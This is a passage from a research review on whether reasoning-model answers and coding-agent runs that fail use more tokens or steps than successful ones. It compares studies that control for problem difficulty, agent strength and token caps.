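There are too few correct runs to say more. Kimi K2.6 solved one problem out of 113, GLM 5.1 solved two and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three. Because there is generally one run per problem, the correct and wrong runs come from different problems, and most of the wrong ones are on problems no human has solved. These limits also apply to the reported gap in length. For example, GLM 5.1 averaged 62,100 tokens on wrong runs and 18,200 on correct ones, but the second average covers only two runs.

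### Whether content also tracks difficulty

All these measures could have the same flaw as length, because hard problems may produce both more abandoned branches and more wrong answers, just as they produce longer runs. There is direct evidence that some features of content do follow difficulty. On HorizonMath, Wang and colleagues counted how often models switched strategy. GLM 5.1 switched 1.04 times per 1,000 tokens on problems with known solutions and 3.00 times on the hardest unsolved ones. Among the unsolved problems, its switching rate rose with difficulty even though it solved none at any level. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that models propose hypotheses more often as mathematics problems get harder and the reasoning gets longer.

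The failed-step fraction holds up best against this objection, because the correlations and the choice among 64 runs compare attempts at the same question, and the deletion experiment compares versions of the same run. Difficulty may explain the deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy, but it can't explain the results of Think@n, which chooses among runs on one problem. The shift that TRACES describes happens within single runs, so it doesn't depend on comparing problems, but it also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The objection applies fully to the HorizonMath comparisons.

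Even with the problem held fixed, a measure of content may partly measure length, since a run that abandons several approaches will usually be longer than one that doesn't. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* holds both the puzzle and the length fixed when it compares correct and wrong runs for words such as "wait" and "actually". The published correlations for the failed-step fraction hold only the question fixed. For most models, though, choosing the run with the fewest abandoned steps worked better than choosing the shortest, which shouldn't have happened if the fraction were just a stand-in for length.

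## Whether wrong answers are still longer when the problem is the same

In reasoning models, wrong answers are usually still longer than correct ones after researchers control for problem difficulty. Without that control, differences in difficulty between problems can make wrong answers longer on average even if length is unrelated to correctness on any one problem. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the gap would disappear when one model attempts the same problem many times. Researchers have tested this on single answers, with controls ranging from rough difficulty labels to 100 runs per question.

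### Sorting questions by labelled difficulty

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave the Omni-MATH problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and to o3-mini at medium and high effort. They grouped the problems into four tiers by labelled difficulty, and within each tier, accuracy still fell as the reasoning got longer. In a regression that controlled for tier and branch of mathematics, each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

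The drop per 1,000 tokens is small at high effort partly because o3-mini used about twice as many tokens or more. Doubling the length of every run would halve this drop even if every answer stayed the same. The difference between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort is more informative, because the two models had very similar distributions of token counts.

The tiers control for difficulty only roughly. They merge more than ten levels of difficulty into four, and a label can't show how hard a problem is for a particular model. GPT-4o, a conventional model also tested, did better on the hardest tier than on the two middle ones. Within one tier, some problems may be routine for o1-mini and others nearly impossible, and it may write more on the nearly impossible ones. Difficulty could then produce the same gap within a tier as it does in a pooled comparison. Ballon and colleagues leave open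 whether models reason more on problems they can't solve or longer reasoning is more likely to end in a mistake.

### Ten answers to each question

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question in GSM8K and in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. They tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters: R1-Distill, which learned from DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, and DeepScaleR, a similar model trained further with reinforcement learning.

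On MATH, wrong answers averaged 6,521 tokens and correct ones 2,907 for R1-Distill, and 6,106 and 2,460 for DeepScaleR. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, where wrong answers averaged 842 tokens and correct ones 667 for R1-Distill, and 3,069 and 1,375 for DeepScaleR. These averages pool different questions, so they don't compare wrong and correct answers to the same problem.

To compare answers to the same question, the researchers ranked each question's ten answers from shortest to longest and calculated accuracy at each rank. R1-Distill's second-shortest answers were the most accurate on MATH, and its fourth-shortest were the most accurate on GSM8K. DeepScaleR's shortest answers were the most accurate on MATH, and its second-shortest were the most accurate on GSM8K. In all four cases, accuracy declined towards the longest answers.

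*To Think or Not to Think* describes a similar peak for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest when a run was about as long as the average correct run on that question, or slightly shorter. Much shorter and much longer runs were less accurate. Part of this peak may come from the method, because the paper compares the correct runs with an average computed from those same runs.

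Su and colleagues also looked for the shortest correct answer to each question. The shortest of the ten answers was correct for more than 60% of questions in every case, and for more than 80% with DeepScaleR. But most of those questions were easy. DeepScaleR got all ten answers right on 64% of the GSM8K questions and 71% of the MATH questions, so the shortest and longest answers to those questions were both correct.

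The paper also argues that models write too little on the hardest questions. In three of the four cases, runs were longest on questions that the model solved occasionally, rather than on those it never solved. DeepScaleR, for example, averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that neither model ever solved, but 6,646 on those that it solved at least once and R1-Distill never did. R1-Distill fit this pattern less well. It averaged 6,500 tokens on the questions neither model solved, but 5,412 on those that it solved at least once and DeepScaleR never did.

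The experiment didn't test whether longer answers would have been right, so it isn't clear that the shorter wrong answers were too short. The model may have been confidently mistaken, or the answer key may contain errors.

### Measuring the gap on each problem

A more direct method is to calculate the gap separately for each problem and then average the results:

$$G = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left(\bar{L}_{i,\text{wrong}} - \bar{L}_{i,\text{right}}\right)$$

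Here $M$ is the set of problems on which the model had both right and wrong runs, and the two terms in brackets are the average lengths of its wrong and right runs on problem $i$. If differences in difficulty between problems were the only cause of the pooled gap, $G$ would be close to zero.

*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem, using 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics collections. It sampled ten answers per problem from R1-Distill and a related 7-billion-parameter model. On problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. These gaps are large, given that the larger model's answers averaged about 11,400 tokens on AIME and fewer on the other collections.

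Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, used many more runs, with 100 per question for reasoning models and 256 for conventional ones. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Reasoning models' wrong answers were longer than their right answers to the same question, and the gap was wider on harder benchmarks such as AIME. Conventional models had little or no gap, except for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME.

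A likely reason is that a conventional model usually works through one solution and stops, whether or not the solution is right. A reasoning model can go back after reaching a contradiction and try something else, so a run that goes badly can become longer.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes the idea that reasoning training creates the link between length and correctness. The study compares the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about equally well in both modes. But this comparison pools different problems, so difficulty could produce the link in either mode. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that conventional models' right and wrong answers to the same problem differ little in length.

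Feng, Kempe and colleagues provide the broadest same-problem evidence. They correlated length with correctness question by question, as they did for abandoned steps. For most of their ten models, shorter runs were more often right in both mathematics and science. The link was most consistent on the three hardest of the six levels of mathematics questions. Results on the easier levels were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link was not significant across GPQA Diamond as a whole, but it was significant on the benchmark's hard graduate-level questions.

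### Picking the shortest of 20 answers

The size of these correlations is hard to translate into a practical choice. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing among 20 sampled answers to each question: taking the one with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, or one at random. The mathematics columns average results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT.

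| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

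Every column covers the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain the results. The evidence against very long answers is stronger than the evidence for very short ones. On mathematics, the longest answers scored 12 to 19 points lower than randomly picked ones, while the shortest scored only 2 to 5 points higher for three of the four models. DeepSeek R1's gain came almost entirely from HMMT, where its shortest answers scored 15 points higher than random ones, a difference of between four and five questions out of 30. On the two AIME tests, its shortest and random answers scored within a point of each other.

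An unusually long answer to a given problem is a reason for some doubt, but it isn't proof of failure, since the longest of R1's 20 answers to each mathematics problem was still right 59% of the time.

Hassid and colleagues also divided the mathematics questions into thirds by each model's success rate. Wrong answers were longer on average in every third that contained any wrong answers, but correct answers also grew longer as the questions got harder. R1's correct answers to its hardest third averaged 23,000 tokens, while its wrong answers to the middle third averaged 20,900. A fixed length limit low enough to reject the wrong answers to easier questions would therefore also reject many correct answers to hard ones.

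The paper's practical method avoids a fixed limit by starting several runs on a question at once, stopping them all when three have finished reasoning, and taking a majority vote among those three. For the same number of reasoning tokens, this was more accurate than a vote over runs that were all allowed to finish, and up to 33% faster. Keeping only the first run to finish worked well when there were few runs. With more runs, an ordinary vote was more accurate for three of the four models, so agreement between answers provides information beyond what length provides.

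The researchers then tested whether shorter reasoning makes better training material. They had QwQ-32B solve 1,000 problems ten times each, and trained three copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest, longest or randomly chosen solutions. The copy trained on the shortest solutions scored 57.9% on the mathematics tests, compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for the randomly chosen ones. This small advantage may not come from length. If shorter solutions are more often correct, the copy trained on them also learned from fewer wrong ones.

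### Newer and larger models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the same-problem comparison on the leading models with several runs per problem. The newer evidence either covers small models or lacks repeated runs. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer wrong answers on three test sets for Qwen3-8B, but it pools the questions in each set instead of comparing answers to the same question.

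*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) covers larger models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but measures response time instead of tokens. GPT-5's median response time was 89.1 seconds for wrong answers and 51.7 seconds for right ones. Its median was also 98.1 seconds for questions with a figure and 41.2 seconds for those without, so question type could account for much of the gap between wrong and right answers.

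*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* comes closest to a replication. It compares right and wrong answers to the same item across six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered each item only once, so the study compares one model's failure with another's success. It adjusts for how much each model usually writes, but an item may still be harder for one model than for another.

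On a test of intuitive reasoning, correct runs were about 28% shorter than wrong runs on the same item. On a test of relational reasoning, correct runs were about 36% longer when the researcher analysed the models alone, but shorter when the analysis included human results and estimated one shared difficulty for each item. Each model made only five to eight errors on the relational test, so neither estimate is reliable. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gap found in mathematics exists on every kind of task.

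### Cut-off runs and repetition

When wrong answers are longer than right ones on the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems can't fully explain the gap, but this doesn't show that the extra tokens did harm. A token cap can produce a gap by itself, because a run that reaches the cap is both very long and usually wrong. Su and colleagues set their cap at about 8,000 tokens, and R1-Distill's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,521, so many of them probably hit the cap. The paper lists the cap as one reason the longest answers do worse.

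Repetition can have the same effect. Yi and colleagues show the end of a run in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped reasoning and was producing fragments such as "Wait" and "the". Suppose a model's correct runs on a problem average 6,000 tokens. Two of its three wrong runs also stop at 6,000, and the third repeats itself until it reaches a cap of 16,000. The wrong runs then average about 9,300 tokens, and the one loop accounts for the whole gap. The loop may not have caused the wrong answer, because the model's reasoning may already have gone wrong when the loop began.

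Hassid and colleagues removed runs that hadn't finished reasoning within 32,768 tokens, many of which were endless loops, and the gap remained. For three of their four models, wrong answers in the hardest third averaged between 15,800 and 22,800 tokens, well below the cap, so cut-off runs are unlikely to explain the gap. This is less certain for DeepSeek R1, whose wrong answers in the hardest third averaged 31,700 tokens. An average that close to the cap would be surprising if every one of those runs had finished by itself.

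### The choice of problems with mixed results

The calculation of $G$ leaves out problems that a model always or never solves. Leaving them out can't create a gap where none exists, because if length and correctness were unrelated on every problem, right and wrong runs would have the same expected length on each remaining problem.

The comparison includes only questions that a model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. In the data from Su and colleagues, these made up 19% to 66% of questions, depending on the model and test. The gap on those questions doesn't show what happens on problems far beyond the model's ability, where there are no successful runs to compare.

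Small samples also make the gap on any one problem unreliable. With ten runs per problem, a problem with nine right answers and one wrong answer counts as much as one with five of each, even though its average wrong-answer length comes from a single run. Wang, Zhu and colleagues greatly reduce this noise by running each question 100 times.

### A bad start that takes a long time to escape

The most plausible harmless explanation is that some runs start badly. Suppose a model attempts one problem 20 times. In 12 runs, it begins with a sound approach, finishes in 5,000 tokens and gets 11 right. In the other eight, it misreads a condition and spends 12,000 tokens trying to resolve the resulting contradictions, and only two of these runs reach the right answer.

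The right runs then average about 6,100 tokens and the wrong ones 11,000. The wrong runs are 80% longer on the same problem because of what happened near the beginning. Stopping every run at 5,000 tokens would correct none of the seven failures and would lose the two recoveries, so the extra tokens were useful on balance, even though most of the runs that used them were wrong.

Several findings fit this account. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often signal a change of direction, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". On mathematics, R1-Distill 32B averaged 95 of these words in correct runs and 352 in wrong ones. Longer runs have room for more such words, but the difference usually remained among runs of similar length, with the exception of DeepSeek R1 on mathematics. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong answers had more of these words, and more hedges such as "perhaps",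 in proportion to their length.

Wang and Reid's matched pairs support the same conclusion. The length gap almost disappeared when both runs followed the same plan, so most of it must come from differences in the plans rather than in how many words the runs used to carry them out.

However, a response can start badly and also be made worse by its extra tokens. When Feng, Kempe and colleagues deleted an abandoned branch from a model's reasoning, the model was more likely to recover, so the text of an early mistake may itself make a later one more likely.

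Training a model to write less is one way to test whether longer reasoning harms accuracy, but the results are hard to interpret. *To Think or Not to Think* describes a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to give correct and short answers. It reasoned more briefly, and its accuracy improved on a notable share of the questions that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. The paper attributes this to cutting unnecessary steps that had overridden correct reasoning. But the training also rewarded correct answers, which could raise accuracy regardless of length. And if the original model had been unlucky on some of those questions, its score on them would probably have risen on a second attempt without any training.

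A smaller intervention might give a clearer answer because it changes a run's length without adding a mistake to its opening. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) takes the beginning of an existing run and replaces only its first token. When the new token was one that usually begins longer reasoning, the model wrote significantly more after the opening, and a token associated with shorter reasoning had the opposite effect. If runs lengthened this way were also less accurate, a bad start couldn't be the reason.

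## Whether failed coding agents still spend more when the task is the same

Coding agents take more steps, often far more, when they fail than when they succeed. But when one agent attempts the same task several times, its high-token runs succeed about as often as its low-token ones. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between tasks. When a reasoning model gives a single answer instead of working as an agent, however, its wrong answers are usually longer than its correct ones, even on the same problem.

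### Failures across different tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counted the steps that the agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus took on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 similar tasks. It counted each thought, action and result separately, so one turn of an agent's loop could add three steps.

Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both sets. The gap was smallest for SWE-agent on Lite, where failed runs averaged 178 steps and successful ones 158, or 12.6% more. It was largest for OpenHands on Verified, where failed runs averaged 99 steps and successful ones 54, or 82.5% more. Failed runs also varied more in length. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that some failures end fairly quickly, while others run long and behave unpredictably.

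They suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation on "doomed attempts". But these averages pool different tasks. On Verified, SWE-agent solved 333 tasks and failed 167, and the 167 were presumably harder. Most failed runs on Verified were also at least partly on track, since between 59% and 67% of them edited all the files that the official repair changes.

### Opposite answers from the same runs

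In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined the link between length and failure with far more data, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combines a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its history. The agents used eight frameworks and 14 models. The share of tasks solved ranged from 15.1% for SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus to 79.2% for Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5.

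Nearly every agent attempted every task once, so the researchers could compare runs by the same agent or runs on the same task. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones. All 19 agents took more steps when they failed, from 14.0% more for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% more for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, so its failures came disproportionately from tasks that required more steps from all the agents.

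To remove that influence, the researchers compared runs on the same task. Every agent failed 55 of the tasks and every agent solved 29, which left 416 with both successes and failures. For each of these, the researchers averaged the steps in successful and failed runs separately. Across the tasks, the averages were 44.0 steps for successful runs and 39.6 for failed ones. Successful runs were longer on average in 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

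Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that task difficulty explains the widely reported link between length and failure. They advise against using length alone to detect failing runs. The advice is sound, but the same-task comparison is also biased because it mixes strong agents with weak ones.

### How agent strength reverses the result

Suppose a strong agent usually takes 50 steps and a weak one takes 35, and each takes five more when it fails. On a task that only the strong agent solves, the successful run has 50 steps and the failed run has 40. The successful run is longer even though failure adds steps for both agents.

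A simple model shows what each comparison measures. Write the number of steps that agent $a$ takes on task $t$ as

$$L_{at} = \alpha_a + \beta_t + \gamma F_{at} + \varepsilon_{at}$$

where $\alpha_a$ is the agent's habitual length, $\beta_t$ is what the task adds or subtracts, and $\varepsilon_{at}$ is chance. $F_{at}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, so $\gamma$ is the number of extra steps that go with failure when the agent and task are the same. The average gap between failed and successful runs is then

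$$\text{same agent, different tasks:}\quad \gamma + (\bar\beta_{\text{failed}} - \bar\beta_{\text{solved}})$$

$$\text{same task, different agents:}\quad \gamma + (\bar\alpha_{\text{failed}} - \bar\alpha_{\text{solved}})$$

The term in brackets is positive for a single agent, because the tasks the agent fails tend to need more steps. It is negative for a single task if the agents that solve the task tend to take more steps in general. In that case, the true value of $\gamma$ lies above −4.4 steps and below the gap that each agent shows across tasks. That range includes zero and positive values, so the reversal doesn't show that an agent's failures are shorter than its own successes on the same task.

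Nearly every agent attempted nearly every task, so a regression could adjust for both agent and task. But each agent attempted a task only once, and without repeated runs there is no way to separate a run that happened to go badly from a task that was especially hard for that agent.

### Reading before editing, and testing afterwards

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents which made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer, with a correlation of −0.78. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on tests and other checks tended to solve more, with a correlation of 0.50. One agent using Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit after about nine steps on average, while the agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing at once.

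Two agents each took 32 steps on the same task from the astronomy library Astropy, but their sequences of actions were very different. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 browsed the code first, tried several patches that failed, and eventually got a passing test. SWE-agent with GPT-4 edited the code on its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors without recovering.

Reading and testing both add steps, and the better agents generally do more of both, which may explain why successful agents take more steps on the same task. Trae with ByteDance's Doubao model is an exception, solving 78.5% of the tasks while using only 0.1% of its steps for validation.

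The correlations are across only 19 agents, and those that read and test more may do better simply because they use stronger models. The researchers also found that these habits hardly changed with the size of the repair. Among the six agents they examined for this, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation for both small and large repairs, while the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. If an agent behaves the same way on every task, we can't tell its good runs from its bad ones by its habits. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest monitoring the first ten steps for premature editing, but on this evidence such a monitor would mostly identify weak agents.

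### Four runs by one agent on one task

Bai and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the individual attempt from that of the agent and the task. They ran eight models in the same framework, OpenHands, and ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Because each ranking compares runs of the same agent on the same task, neither agent strength nor task difficulty can explain a difference in accuracy between the ranks.

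The most expensive run on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases two runs on the same task differed 30-fold in tokens. Accuracy was slightly lower for the cheapest runs and nearly the same for all the others, so failed and successful runs must cost about the same. The lower accuracy of the cheapest runs suggests that some attempts failed because the agent stopped too soon.

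Counting only output tokens gives a somewhat different result. Accuracy still improved at intermediate levels but declined among the runs with the most output. Output tokens exclude the history an agent rereads, which makes up most of its total. The total count may therefore hide a weaker version in agents of the pattern seen in single answers.

The study is good evidence against a large gap on typical tasks, but its flat result may hide a moderate one on borderline tasks, because it includes tasks that a model always or never solves. Suppose a model has mixed results on a fifth of the tasks, and on those, the runs that use the most tokens are ten percentage points less accurate than the others. Averaged over all the tasks, the difference is only two points.

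In more expensive runs, agents also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that many costly failures involve going back and forth without making progress. But their analysis compares cheap runs with expensive ones, not failures with successes, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to reopen a file. Reopening a file to check an edit is also a normal part of programming, and repetition was common even when models succeeded. On the 230 tasks that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats.

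### Tasks that every model solved or failed

Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Task difficulty could explain why any one model used more tokens on the failed tasks, but it can't easily explain why the increase differed between models, because they all faced the same two sets. Kimi K2 also used more tokens on the solved tasks, which may explain part of its larger increase.

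Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when they won't solve a task, so they keep searching and retrying. If so, the number of tokens a failed run uses depends partly on how long the particular model keeps trying. Some retrying is probably unavoidable, because an agent can't determine in advance whether its next attempt will fail.

In the data from Mehtiyev and Assunção, the 55 tasks that no agent solved were 11% of the benchmark and used 12.4% of the compute. By these figures, the average run on one of them used only about 15% more compute than the average run on the other tasks.

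Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for measuring it from the agents' own results. Each SWE-bench Verified task has an expert estimate of how long a developer would need. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

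The ratings also understate how hard some tasks are for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 unsolved tasks whose official repair changes at most ten lines in one file. Experts had estimated that all 12 would take under an hour, and four of them under 15 minutes. In ten of the 12, the best agent misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, often treating a symptom instead of its cause. These expert ratings, like Omni-MATH's difficulty tiers, therefore control only roughly for how hard a task is for an agent.

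### Longer projects and mixed agents

Newer benchmarks use much longer tasks, but their comparisons of failed and successful runs control for fewer factors. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and framework on 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or reproducing Slack. Each combination attempted each project five times, and the 1,300 runs averaged 27.2 million tokens.

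The researchers ranked all the runs on each project by token use and divided them into fifths. The lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest 8.3%. If the ranking includes every run, each fifth has about 260 runs, and the percentages represent roughly 29 and 22 successes. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

The ranking also mixes agents that use very different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 framework and 4.8 million in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Its typical Codex runs will therefore tend to rank above its typical Terminus 2 runs, whether or not they are going well. The results for individual projects mix agents too. On a project to convert robotics software from one machine-learning library to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs used 9.0 million. The medians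 were much closer on a project to align biological networks, at 18.5 million and 19.5 million. The fourfold gap on the robotics project could mean that the failed runs struggled, or that an agent that uses few tokens happened to be good at that project.

Some failed runs use many tokens because the time limits are two to ten hours long. Of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, 31.4% were timeouts. In another 7.6%, the agent stopped prematurely, which would tend to reduce token use. An average across all failures combines both kinds.

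Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, tested coding agents on projects that change over 5 to 15 rounds. In each round, a simulated user adds or revises requirements, and the agent continues from its own earlier code. The run ends the first time the code fails the tests. At the same round number, failing runs produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones. The ratio was lowest in round 1, based on 723 failures, and highest in round 6, based on only 54.

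Comparing runs from the same round keeps the longer histories of later rounds from distorting the result. But it doesn't hold the agent or the project fixed, and the agents differed in how much they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 734,000 output tokens per full project, while Claude Opus 4.7 produced about 50,000. Both were among the three best agents, so both often reached the later rounds. If Opus 4.6 accounts for an unusually large share of the 54 failures in round 6, the average for failures will be high even if its failed runs were no longer than its successful ones.

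Shen and colleagues warn that the direction of cause is unclear, because code in a worse state could both require more work and make failure more likely. Another of their results supports this explanation, since the same model could solve 57% of the failed rounds when it started from correct earlier work. Two runs on the same task may therefore differ in difficulty by the sixth round, because each agent has to build on its own mistakes.

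An agent can also take more steps when it fails without using more tokens. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 40 runs from each of three agents, and about ten runs per agent succeeded. OpenHands took more turns when it failed, but its successful runs used more input tokens and about the same number of output tokens. The researchers suggest that the extra context helped. But with about ten successful runs on different tasks, a few large files could account for the difference.

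Another agent in the study, RepairAgent, averaged 40 turns in failed runs and 22 in successful ones. Its limit was 40 turns, so nearly every failed run must have reached it. RepairAgent is designed to keep trying until it finds a repair or has to stop, so its failed runs are almost bound to be longer.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on token use, reports that accuracy peaks at intermediate token use and that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. Both findings have support, but the comparisons behind them control for different things.

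| Study | Measure | Held fixed | What varies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majgaonkar and colleagues | Steps | Agent | Task | Failed runs 12.6% to 82.5% longer |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção, same agent | Steps | Agent | Task | Failed runs 14.0% to 111.9% longer |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção, same task | Steps | Task | Agent | Successful runs longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6 |
| Bai and colleagues, by cost | Total cost | Agent and task | Repeated run | Accuracy rises slightly, then levels off |
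| Bai and colleagues, by output | Output tokens | Agent and task | Repeated run | Accuracy rises, then falls in the longest runs |
| Desai and colleagues | Input and output tokens | Task | Agent and repeated run | 11.3% pass in the lowest fifth, 8.3% in the highest |
| Shen and colleagues | Output tokens | Round number | Agent, task and repeated run | Failing rounds use 1.1 to 3.1 times as many |
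| Bouzenia and Pradel, OpenHands | Input tokens | Agent | Task | Successful runs use more |

### Recoveries and lost repairs

One reason token use predicts success so poorly on the same task may be that high-token runs include many recoveries, in which an agent runs a test, sees that its repair failed, and tries something else. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) counted repair attempts in a different kind of work, in which agents diagnose and repair faults in simulated cloud systems. Stratus, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, made an average of 1.88 repair attempts when it diagnosed the fault correctly and 3.82 when its diagnosis was wrong.

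Stratus still repaired the system in 61.5% of the cases it had misdiagnosed, compared with 89.2% of those it had diagnosed correctly. These figures pool different faults, and the misdiagnosed ones were probably harder. The extra attempts were a sign of trouble, but they also let the agent recover, so stopping an agent as soon as it starts to struggle would lose many eventual successes.

In other long runs, the agent finds a repair and then loses it. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a run in which RepairAgent had found a plausible repair by its fifth turn, but then submitted an empty edit while trying to refine it. The resulting confusion lasted until turn 38. In one of the 12 small unsolved tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, the best agent wrote a correct repair and then abandoned it. These cases resemble harmful overthinking in single answers, but neither study measures how often agents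 lose repairs this way.

Repetition may be a better warning sign than total token count. Bouzenia and Pradel calculated how often an agent repeated its previous action exactly. For RepairAgent, the share was 11.3% in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover, the third agent in their study, it was 7.3% in failed runs and zero in successful ones. These are shares of all consecutive pairs of actions, so a longer run doesn't automatically have a higher figure.

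Desai and colleagues also measured the longest streak of identical tool calls in each *SWE-Marathon* run. Claude Code's pass rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% in those with the longest. This comparison is less reliable, since a long run has more chances to contain a long streak. Both results also pool different tasks, so a hard task could cause the repetition as well as the failure.

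## What two-peaked cost distributions show

A chart of how many tokens a model used on each problem in a benchmark sometimes has two peaks, with mostly successful runs in the low-token peak and mostly failures in the high-token one. The second peak can come from a mix of easy and hard problems, a token cap, loops, or a switch between short and long thinking, so it isn't a reliable measure of how badly the model was struggling.

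A peak is a range of token counts that contains more runs than the ranges on either side of it. Many distributions have only one peak, at low token counts, and a long tail with fewer runs as the count rises. Failed runs can use most of the tokens whether there is one peak or two, so their share of the total doesn't show that there are two.

### The same failures under two caps

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems once each with a cap of 100,000 tokens. It solves 60 at 8,000 tokens each, gives up on 10 at 40,000 tokens, and reaches the cap on the other 30. The table compares these results with two possible results of doubling the cap. In the last column, 15 of the 30 capped runs succeed at 150,000 tokens each.

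| | Cap of 100,000 | Cap of 200,000, no new solutions | Cap of 200,000, 15 new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Runs that reach the cap | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Total tokens | 3.88 million | 6.88 million | 6.13 million |
| Failures' share of tokens | 88% | 93% | 55% |
| Tokens per solved problem | about 65,000 | about 115,000 | about 82,000 |

In the middle column, the upper peak has moved from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, although the model solved exactly the same problems. The cap determines where this peak falls. The last column also has a peak at 200,000, but half of the runs that used to fail at the cap now reach a solution. For someone deciding whether to pay for a larger cap, the difference in solutions is what matters.

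Real runs can show the pattern in the last column. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on one type of task, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With a cap of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task fell at least eightfold, even though the cap had doubled. Failed runs may also be making progress when they end. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, reports that partial scores kept rising for hours in runs that never solved the task.

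### Easy and hard problems

Difficulty alone can produce two peaks if a benchmark has many routine problems, many nearly impossible ones and few in between. The two groups also have to be far enough apart. If they are equally large, and costs in each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined distribution has two peaks only when

$$|\mu_{\text{hard}} - \mu_{\text{easy}}| > 2\sigma$$

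where $\mu$ is the average of each group. Token counts tend to vary by multiples, so a logarithmic scale suits them best. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, a typical hard problem must cost more than four times as much as a typical easy one. With a smaller gap, the two groups merge into one broad hump.

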